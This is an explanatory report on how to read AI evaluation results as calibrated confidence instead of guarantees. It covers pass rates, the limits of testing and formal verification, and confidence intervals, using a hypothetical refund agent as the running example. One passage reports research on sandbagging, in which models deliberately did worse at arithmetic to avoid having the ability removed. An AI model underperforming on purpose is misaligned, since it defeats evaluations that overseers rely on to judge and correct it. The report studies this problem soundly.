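# Reporting AI evaluation results as calibrated confidence, not as guarantees

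## What does an evaluation result claim?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI system's behaviour or abilities, with a rule for scoring the results. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as standardised tests that compare systems on a fixed set of tasks. Others study people as well as the system. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of what a model can produce from tests of what it changes in the world. A benchmark can show that a chatbot answers virology questions correctly, but testing whether those answers would help anybody misuse virology requires an uplift study, in which some testers attempt a task with the model and others without it. The most common result of an evaluation is a pass rate, the share of test cases on which the scorer accepted the system's output.

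Developers test their own models before release and publish the results in a report called a system card. Outside researchers and governments also run evaluations. A team at Princeton University measured the reliability of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over more than 500 benchmark runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme of independent evaluations on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

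The people who act on an evaluation result are often not the people who ran the evaluation. A decision maker here means anyone who must act on a result, such as a buyer, an executive, a regulator or a minister. Decision makers sometimes act because an evaluation could not rule something out. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

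### The refund agent

Suppose a vendor sells a customer-service agent, an AI system that talks with customers and can issue refunds on its own. The vendor tests it on 200 refund requests and marks its handling of each as a pass or a fail. A serious error, for this product, is a large wrong payment. The agent passes 196 cases and makes no serious errors. A retailer considering the agent then finds one line in the vendor's brochure: "98% accurate, no serious errors."

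A score of 196 out of 200 is 98%. The retailer could take that figure as a record of what the agent did on those 200 cases, an estimate of how it would do on similar cases, or a forecast of how it will behave with the retailer's own customers. Buyers mostly care about the forecast, but the test most directly supports the record of the 200 cases.

### Three statements behind one pass rate

A count can mislead readers who misunderstand the scoring rule behind it. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as assistants to simulated users, which were other language models playing people with particular needs. In the travel-planning tasks, the assistant earned credit for each choice it recorded on the traveller's behalf and nothing for a choice it left open. GPT-6 Astra came sixteenth of 19 models by that rule, but first on a separate score for meeting the needs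 that travellers had voiced. Some travellers had asked for a reason before any irrevocable choice, and an assistant that respected the request could lose credit under the first rule. Both scores describe the same conversations accurately, but a reader who saw only one would form a different idea of the model depending on which it was.

Using the record to estimate performance on similar cases requires evidence about where the cases came from. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report a single number without specifying which they mean. In an analysis of 22 language models, NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on the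 fixed questions but not once the analysis accounts for the choice of questions. For the refund agent, the estimate would need some account of how the vendor picked the 200 cases, and an interval around the 98% to allow for chance in which cases were picked.

It also needs a definition of "similar". Among the 20 models that Deng and colleagues compared, MiniMax M3 had the highest score in health consultation and the lowest in customer service. Even within one kind of task, results can depend on the user. When the researchers kept the travel tasks fixed and replaced a neutral traveller with a sceptical one who liked to compare options, the share of choices that the assistants recorded fell from 78.8% to 53.2%, while the quality of the recorded choices hardly changed. Similarly, 200 refund requests from patient, well-organised customers are a sample of requests from that kind of customer, not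 of all refund requests.

The forecast about real use needs still more evidence, because the conditions change along with the cases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a real deceptive advertising case over a claim like the vendor's. Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind the detector had been trained or tuned to classify academic writing, but Workado's customers submitted marketing text. On non-academic text, it was correct around 53 percent of the time. The case ended in a settlement, so these remain the agency's allegations, but the FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence.

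A similar problem arises in evaluations of customer service agents, where a second language model commonly plays the customer because people are slow and expensive. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with people on 18 retail tasks, such as returning or changing an order, from a widely used benchmark of this type. The agent, built on the now old GPT-4o, stayed the same. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with participants in the United States. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with these participants.

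Part of that second gap may be an artefact of how the researchers sorted the tasks. They used five simulated runs per task, and an agent whose true success rate on a task is 20% will fail all five about a third of the time. This does not explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%. The agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so tasks that scored 60% were, if anything, probably a little easier than they looked. There were only three tasks at each level of difficulty, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a buyer could not correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount, because the errors ran in both directions. The errors also depended on who the customers were. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English.

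Simulation can be good enough for choosing which versions of an agent to test on real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank runs new versions of its card-service agent against simulated customers, then compares the promising ones with the old version in an A/B test on real customers. Scores from simulated and real conversations correlated highly across four versions of an earlier agent. Four versions are weak evidence of a correlation, and two of the authors work for the company that makes the simulator. These limits matter less because the bank uses simulation only to choose what to try next. The live test then measures real customers' behavior and satisfaction, which simulated customers cannot supply. With one new model, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage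 points, and satisfaction did not change significantly. The simulator also generates the replies of the bank's internal systems, so it cannot reveal faults in them. Likewise, testing a refund agent only against a simulated payment system cannot reveal faults in the real one.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that combining studies often fails to bridge these gaps, even when every study is sound, because one study may not establish what the next one assumes. Suppose the retailer knows from its own records that supervisors catch nine in ten of the wrong refunds that human clerks issue. It might conclude that the same checks would reduce a 2% failure rate to 0.2%. But the records cover only clerks' mistakes, and nobody has shown that supervisors would spot an agent's mistakes as easily, or at the pace at which an agent makes them. Reynolds gives an example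 from legal research. Vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) based on how they had built them, but Magesh and colleagues later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

The question "is it a valid test?" is therefore incomplete. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts an account from educational testing in which validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. The same 200 cases could thus be excellent evidence for the record but poor evidence for the forecast. On this account, an evaluator first states the inference, then the conditions under which it would hold, then the evidence that those conditions are met.

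### Guarantees, confidence and calibration

A guarantee is a claim that a stated property holds in every case within a stated scope. "The agent never refunds more than the customer paid" is a guarantee, and a single excessive refund refutes it. Engineers in some older industries must show that a system meets a numerical reliability threshold. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours or complete tasks correctly every time.

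Confidence is a probability that someone attaches to a claim. An evaluator might be 90% confident that the refund agent will handle at least 95% of this retailer's requests correctly. The 95% describes the agent's performance, while the 90% describes how sure the evaluator is of the claim. A pass rate of 98% is the share of test cases the agent passed, not a level of confidence. Someone still has to work out which claim it supports and how much confidence in that claim it justifies.

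Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often such claims turn out true. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard definition. If *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* equals 1 when the claim proves correct and 0 when it does not, then calibration requires

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

for every value *p* that the forecaster uses. In words, of all the claims made at 90%, nine in ten should come true. A single claim at 90% can come true or not, but it cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated alone. Checking calibration takes a run of claims with known outcomes.

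Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose an assessor advises buyers on 100 AI products, 80 of which go on to do what the buyers needed. If the assessor said "80%" every time, the record is perfectly calibrated, but no buyer learned which 20 to avoid. A second assessor says "95%" about 80 of the products, of which 76 work out, and "20%" about the other 20, of which four do. This record is also perfectly calibrated, and it helps buyers choose. Lin and colleagues trace the distinction to forecasting research from the 1970s and 1980s, which separated reliability (whether the stated probabilities match the outcomes) from resolution (whether they differ between likely and unlikely cases). A useful statement of confidence needs both. An evaluator who always gives the average for products of that type will usually be well calibrated, but will be of little help to someone choosing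 between two of them.

### Doubt about the number and doubt about the evidence

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct from indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and a report can express it as a probability or a range. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the underlying knowledge, and reports usually convey it through a list of caveats or a grade for the evidence.

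Their clearest example is a criminal trial. A forensic expert testifies that the chance of a randomly chosen person matching the DNA from the scene is one in ten million. That figure expresses direct uncertainty by showing how strongly the match counts against the accused. Reading it as a one in ten million chance of innocence is a common mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. A defence lawyer who asks how large the DNA database was, or whether someone contaminated the sample, is raising indirect uncertainty. The answers may leave the expert's figure unchanged but still remove the jury's reason to believe it.

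Indirect uncertainty is easily lost between the people who assess the evidence and the people who read about it. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of the dossier on Iraqi weapons that the British government published in September 2002. The intelligence assessments behind it included warnings about the limits of the sources. The Butler Review, a 2004 official inquiry, found no deliberate distortion but called it a serious weakness that the dossier had not made those warnings clear enough.

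For the refund agent, direct uncertainty would be a range around the 98%. Indirect uncertainty would cover who wrote the 200 cases, whether real people or a language model played the customers, who decided what counted as a pass, and whether the version on sale is the version that was tested. Another 2,000 cases from the same source would narrow the range considerably but would not resolve any of the indirect uncertainty.

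## Why can no set of tests certify an AI system as correct?

The vendor of the refund agent could add test cases for years and still have no grounds to guarantee that the agent handles every request correctly. The basic reason applies to all software, and programmers have known it since the 1960s.

### More inputs than anyone can try

Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Each multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, but testing all 2⁵⁴ possible ones would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users still needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

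Even a short message to an AI system has far more possible forms than a pair of 27-bit numbers. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, try every possible input to prove that a property always holds. Even trying each input once may not be enough, because many AI products choose their words partly at random and can answer the same message well one time and badly the next.

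Programmers can often avoid this problem with ordinary software because they can read its code. In *Structured programming*, a working note of August 1969, Dijkstra argued that a proof of correctness should depend only on the text of the program. Suppose the retailer's old refund software contains a single rule: pay the requested amount if it is no more than the customer paid, and otherwise refuse. There are millions of possible amounts, but a programmer who reads the rule can see that it sorts them into two groups. Three tests, one just below the limit, one at it and one just above, will show nearly everything about the rule, because nothing in the code could make it treat a $30 refund differently from a $31 refund if both are within the limit.

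A large language model has no such rule to read. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and researchers can only partly work out from them which requests the model will treat alike. The model may respond differently to requests that look equivalent to a person. *Limitations*, part of a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reports that relabelling multiple-choice options from (A) to (1), or adding a single space, could shift a model's accuracy by around 5 percentage points. Those models are now old, but it is still impossible to list in advance all the changes that make no difference. Passing a test with one wording of a refund request is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the model will handle other wordings correctly.

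### How long a test would have to run

A buyer might give up on proof and ask only for evidence that serious errors are extremely rare. An often-quoted target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not an unreasonable demand, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

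Suppose that failures occur at random at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *t* hours of testing is then e^(−*λt*). To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a billion hours, a tester has to run the system for so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a failure:

e^(−*t*/10⁹) = 0.05, so *t* = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

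That is about 340,000 years without a failure. (The shortcut for this calculation is called the rule of three, after the 3 in the answer.) Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the time to 34 years.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli published a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their requirement was ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

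Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from what a person believes before the test and update that belief with the result. For someone who begins with no opinion, the probability that a system will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 but only a one in ten chance of another 9,000. An even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. Someone with good prior reasons to trust the system needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand essentially has to believe before the test that the system can achieve this.

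Fixing each fault as it appears helps less and less. When Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Common faults tend to appear early, so those that remain are rarer. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free testing before the fix is weaker evidence about the system after it. An AI vendor faces the same problem each time it updates the model.

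Few AI products need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and vendors can test many of them much faster than customers use them. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month, but takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need about 16 days of testing even for their strict requirement. The refund agent is more like this system than like flight control. To support a claim that it makes at most one large wrong payment per million requests, the vendor would need to run about three million test requests with no such payment, which is expensive but possible.

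The vendor would also need a way to tell whether the agent handled each of the three million requests correctly. Butler and Finelli warned that checking the answers often makes a test much slower than normal operation. When Littlewood and Strigini revisited Butler and Finelli's argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt had shifted to whether the simulation and the automatic judge of the output could be trusted. For an AI agent, both the simulated customer and the judge are often language models. If the judge has the same blind spot as the agent, the agent can make the same mistake every time and still pass all three million tests.

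### A failed attempt does not prove inability

Some evaluations look for abilities that developers hope a model lacks, such as breaking into computers. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that these tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. If a model exploits a security flaw during a test, testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they have no principled way to tell whether it lacks the ability or they failed to bring it out.

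Their main example involves GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. In a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, the model initially succeeded on 5% of the flaws. Another team then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt at each and all of them with several attempts. More runs with the original tools would not have revealed this, because they would only have measured the 5% more precisely and made readers more confident in a misleading number.

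Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that evaluations could in principle support a limited negative claim about what attackers cannot get a model to do. To judge the risk of human misuse, evaluators need to know what attackers could get out of the model, which may be less than everything it can do. Evaluators who can retrain the model have an advantage over attackers who cannot, as long as nobody leaks or steals the model's weights (the numbers that define it). Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations are good enough to support such a claim.

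Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about a model that acts on aims of its own, because it might deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Limitations* describes an experiment in which several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately did worse at arithmetic when they had information that high scores would lead developers to remove the ability. The textbook accepts that tests cannot prove an ability absent, but it describes the limits of evaluation as significant but not insurmountable, partly because further training on a task can greatly reduce sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart considered this remedy but argue that it fails for abilities beyond those of humans, since nobody can supply examples to train on. Retraining therefore weakens their argument only for skills that people already have, such as finding known types of security flaw.

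### Correct according to what?

Butler and Finelli remark that software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification, the statement of what it should do. The specification of Dijkstra's circuit was the rules of multiplication. Part of the refund agent's specification, that it should never pay out more than the customer paid, is almost as clear. But two experienced managers might disagree about whether it should refund a customer who missed the deadline by two days because of a hospital stay, and the vendor's test will count as correct whichever answer the person who wrote the marking rule preferred.

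A complete specification would have to settle every such case in advance, and if the retailer could write those rules, it would have much less need for a language model. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) makes the related point that no software is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A useful claim of dependability therefore has to specify exactly which respects and conditions it covers.

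Software can translate a company's written policy into a formal specification, but the translation may be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translations usually follow the grammar of the formal language but often miss the intended meaning. An engineer could then prove that an agent's plan satisfies a rule the company never meant to set.

### What formal verification can prove

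Formal verification avoids the limits of testing by proving mathematically that a system has a property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. AI is now making such proofs much less work to produce. Donaldson describes the leading models of late 2025 as a step change in this work, and their mistakes do little harm because a conventional program checks every step.

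Those are proofs about code that people can read. For neural networks, the most widely studied property is local robustness (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). A network is locally robust around an image it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every image that differs from it by no more than a small, stated amount. There are too many such images to test, so a verifier calculates, layer by layer, the range of values the network could produce for them. If the correct label has the highest score throughout the output range, the verifier has proved the property.

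The calculated ranges can be too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, so both results lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds them. A method that tracks only the ranges gives a range of −4 to 4 for the total, but the total is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A sound method never certifies a false property, but the excess width builds up from layer to layer until the verifier can only return "unknown". More exact methods split the inputs into smaller regions and check each one, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially.

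*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks that the organisers of an annual competition set for these tools. The table lists some of those tasks, but the tools did not necessarily prove the properties involved.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | Every point in a region around known paraphrases gets the right label |
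| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after changes to between one and all of the pixels |

The proposed vision transformers were cut down to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify. Large language models are also transformers, but they have billions of parameters.

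The sentence classifiers come closest to the refund agent. One deals with users who ask whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the verifier then checks a small network on every point in a box that contains the numbers for known paraphrases. The proof does not cover the language model, or new paraphrases whose numbers fall outside the box. It also may not hold on every computer. Kaulen and colleagues report inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently.

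Research in 2026 has extended these limits, though not to the models behind current AI products. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights by dividing the work between two processors, but the network had a single hidden layer and they were testing memory use. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with transformers up to the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its certificates cover small neighbourhoods around particular inputs. Agarwal and colleagues approximate a one-layer transformer with a simpler type of machine that is easier to analyse.

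### A proof reaches as far as its specification

Even if verifiers could handle the largest models, a proof would cover only the properties in its specification. Donaldson points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification itself. Donaldson's current project aims to verify the software that runs language models. This software has an unusually clean specification, because a model's next token depends on its weights and the preceding text through a well-defined mathematical function. A complete proof would show that the software computes this function correctly, but not that the model's answer was true or that the customer deserved the refund.

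The retailer might benefit more from a proof about the ordinary code around the model. The vendor could put a short program between the agent and the payment system that blocks any refund larger than the original price, and then prove that it always does so. The limit would hold whatever the model did. But if the program checks each payment separately, the agent could refund the same order twice and both payments would pass.

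Checking an agent's actions as it takes them is the only approach in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* with demonstrated use in live products. The guarantees from these checks cover only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that handled transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete the task safely.

A proof can give complete assurance about a single output when the specification is clear. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's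 community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate applies only to the theorem. It would be equally valid if Claude had first produced a thousand false proofs, because the checker would have rejected them, so it doesn't show how often Claude is right about anything else. The next proof will need its own check, and there is no equivalent of Lean for tasks such as deciding whether a customer's excuse is good enough.

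### What certificates mean in other industries

Regulators do certify aircraft and approve medicines, although nobody can test those in every possible situation either. Their certificates make narrower claims than "correct".

The billion-hour target for airliners excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini quote the industry's guidance on aircraft software, which explains that numerical limits on software errors were considered but rejected because no available method gave results that deserved enough confidence. The guidance instead described good practice for developing and documenting the software, so a certificate on this basis mainly shows that the developer followed a demanding process. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were accepting an insufficient method because a sufficient one did not exist. Others later used the same arithmetic to defend the guidance, arguing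 that it makes no sense to require a demonstration that nobody can give. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, does recommend statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises that showing extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

A good process is evidence, but a record of past successes supports less confidence than it might seem to. If a developer's method has succeeded on all *n* of its previous products, and an assessor knows nothing else, the expected probability of success on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes, that is 90%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A newly trained AI model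 may differ from its predecessor in ways that its developer has to discover by testing.

Some industries therefore limit how much depends on the software. Draft guidance for the British nuclear industry in 1991 did not let assessors assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

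Regulators approve a medicine for a stated condition, dose and group of patients when they judge that its benefits outweigh its risks. Clinical trials usually include too few people to reveal very rare side effects, so companies and regulators keep collecting reports after the medicine goes on sale. Regulators can then restrict or withdraw it. Approval does not mean that the medicine will work for every patient or harm none.

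A certificate for the refund agent could work similarly. It could record how the vendor built and tested the agent, which request types and payment sizes the tests covered, and who will watch for errors after launch. It would need review whenever the vendor changed the model. It could also include how sure the assessor is. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the main change they would make to their original paper was to emphasize confidence more. An assessor can never be certain that a system fails less than once in 10,000 requests, because the tests and the assumptions behind them may be wrong. But the assessor can attach a probability to that claim and say how much more testing a stronger claim would need.

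## What can be inferred from a pass rate?

The vendor's claim that its refund agent is "98% accurate, no serious errors" is based on one test of 200 cases, in which the agent passed 196 and made no large wrong payments. Statistics can quantify the sampling uncertainty in both results, which comes from testing only some cases or running each only a few times. The simplest calculations assume that the vendor marked every case correctly and drew the cases independently and at random from the kind of requests the buyer will receive.

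### A range around 98%

The usual way to express sampling uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The true value here is the share of all such requests that the agent would handle acceptably. If *p̂* is the observed pass rate and *n* the number of cases, the textbook interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

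The square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far the pass rate in a sample of this size tends to be from the true rate. For 196 out of 200 it is about 0.99 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 96.1% to 99.9%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended that evaluators publish a standard error beside every score, when most reports of language model evaluations gave none.

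For the refund agent, though, both ends of this interval are too high. The upper end is almost 99.9%, but an agent with a true pass rate of 99.9% would fail four or more of 200 cases in only about one test in 18,000. The lower end is above 95.5%, even though an agent with a true rate of 95.5% would fail four or fewer cases in about one test in 20.

The formula uses the observed pass rate to estimate the standard error, so a lucky agent with few failures gets a small standard error as well as a high score. If the agent had passed 197 cases, the interval would have extended past 100%. If it had passed all 200, the interval would have shrunk to a single point, wrongly implying that the test had proved the agent perfect.

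Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. With *z* = 1.96, it is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n*)/(1 + *z*²/*n*) ± *z*/(1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²).

The idea behind the formula is to take each possible true rate, work out the standard error for an agent with that rate, and keep the rate if the observed 98% lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. At a true rate of 95%, the standard error is 1.54 points, so 98% is just close enough. At 99.9%, the standard error is only 0.22 points, and 98% is more than eight standard errors away. The remaining rates run from about 95.0% to 99.2%. This interval extends further below 98% than above it, and an agent that passed all 200 cases would get an interval of 98.1% to 100% instead of a single point.

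The difference could change a decision. A retailer that required at least 96% accuracy would conclude that the agent had met the requirement if it used the textbook interval, but that it needed more evidence if it used Wilson's.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, ran simulations to check how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, and computed intervals by several methods. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the test results, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

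Those figures are averages over all possible accuracies, and the textbook interval's coverage is lowest near 0% and 100%. If an agent's true rate is 98%, a textbook interval from 200 cases contains that rate about 91% of the time, and a Wilson interval about 93%. Evaluators who need at least 95% coverage at every true rate can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is usually wider than necessary. For the refund agent, it runs from about 95.0% to 99.5%.

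Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than their recommendations suggest. Miller defends the textbook formula for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works well with thousands. But they point out that small tests are becoming more common, because questions that only experts can write and mark are expensive. FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories contained fewer than three. A model's score in one category therefore comes from a very small test, even if the whole benchmark is large. Standard software computes Wilson's interval in one line, so there is little reason to use the textbook formula for a single pass rate.

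### No errors in 200 cases

The claim of "no serious errors" needs a different calculation. Suppose the agent makes a serious error on each request with probability *q*. The chance that it makes none in *n* independent requests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *q*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%.

The test therefore doesn't rule out serious errors in up to about 1.5% of requests. At that rate, a retailer with 10,000 refund requests a month would make about 150 large wrong payments each month.

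The rule of three, the shortcut from the airliner calculation, gives almost the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *q* the logarithm of 1 − *q* is very close to −*q*, so the bound is approximately 3/*n*, or 1.5% for 200 cases.

People who monitor drug safety use this rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators prefer it to counting voluntary reports from doctors and patients. The same article warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more common than it is. The bound is the highest rate the test has not ruled out, not an estimate of the actual rate. After 200 clean cases, it is still hard to tell whether the refund agent's true rate of serious errors is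 1% or one in a million.

The bound also depends on which cases could have revealed the error. If only 20 of the 200 requests involved expensive orders, the other 180 gave the agent little opportunity to make a large wrong payment. For expensive orders alone, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see a claim such as "no serious adverse effects were seen" to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a vendor's marking script never compared the payment with the order, the vendor would report no serious errors even if the agent had made some.

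Strong claims about rare errors need much larger tests. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the vendor needs about 30,000 cases without a serious error. If one serious error occurs, the vendor needs about 47,000 cases in total, with no other serious errors. At 99% confidence, the vendor needs about 46,000 cases without a serious error, because the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6. The exact formula works at any confidence level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this as a reason to prefer it to the rule of three for small early trials.

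### Cases that resemble each other

Suppose the vendor's staff created the 200 requests by writing 40 situations, such as a parcel that arrived damaged, and changing the names, products and prices to make five variants of each. An agent will probably pass all five damaged-parcel variants if it understands the relevant policy, and fail several if it doesn't. Once the evaluator has seen the agent handle one variant, the other four add less information than four new situations would.

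Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each situation has *m* variants and results for two variants of the same situation have correlation *ρ*, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective number of independent cases. With five variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the vendor's 200 cases are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. The upper bound on the rate of serious errors becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/67), or about 4.4%, almost three times the original figure.

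| Correlation between variants | Effective cases | 95% interval for the pass rate (Wilson) | 95% upper bound on serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 95.0% to 99.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 91.2% to 99.6% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 40 | 87.9% to 99.7% | 7.2% |

A vendor that has observed no serious errors cannot estimate how strongly such errors are correlated. It could still calculate the upper bound for several assumed correlations, as *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* did. That paper pooled three trials in which young children received repeated dental treatments, and found no harm related to the treatment. It could not estimate the correlation between harms in the same child, so it calculated the upper bound for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1.

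When a test does include failures, the evaluator can estimate the effect from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average score. The evaluator then adds up these products, doubles the total, divides it by *n*², where *n* is the number of questions, and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. The square root of this sum is the clustered standard error. If the model tends to pass or fail the questions in a group together, the products are mostly positive and the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one.

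Miller applied this to Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The standard error grew by only 10% on RACE-H, a reading test based on school examinations. It almost doubled on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, and tripled on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as dividing the number of independent questions by nine, so DROP's questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

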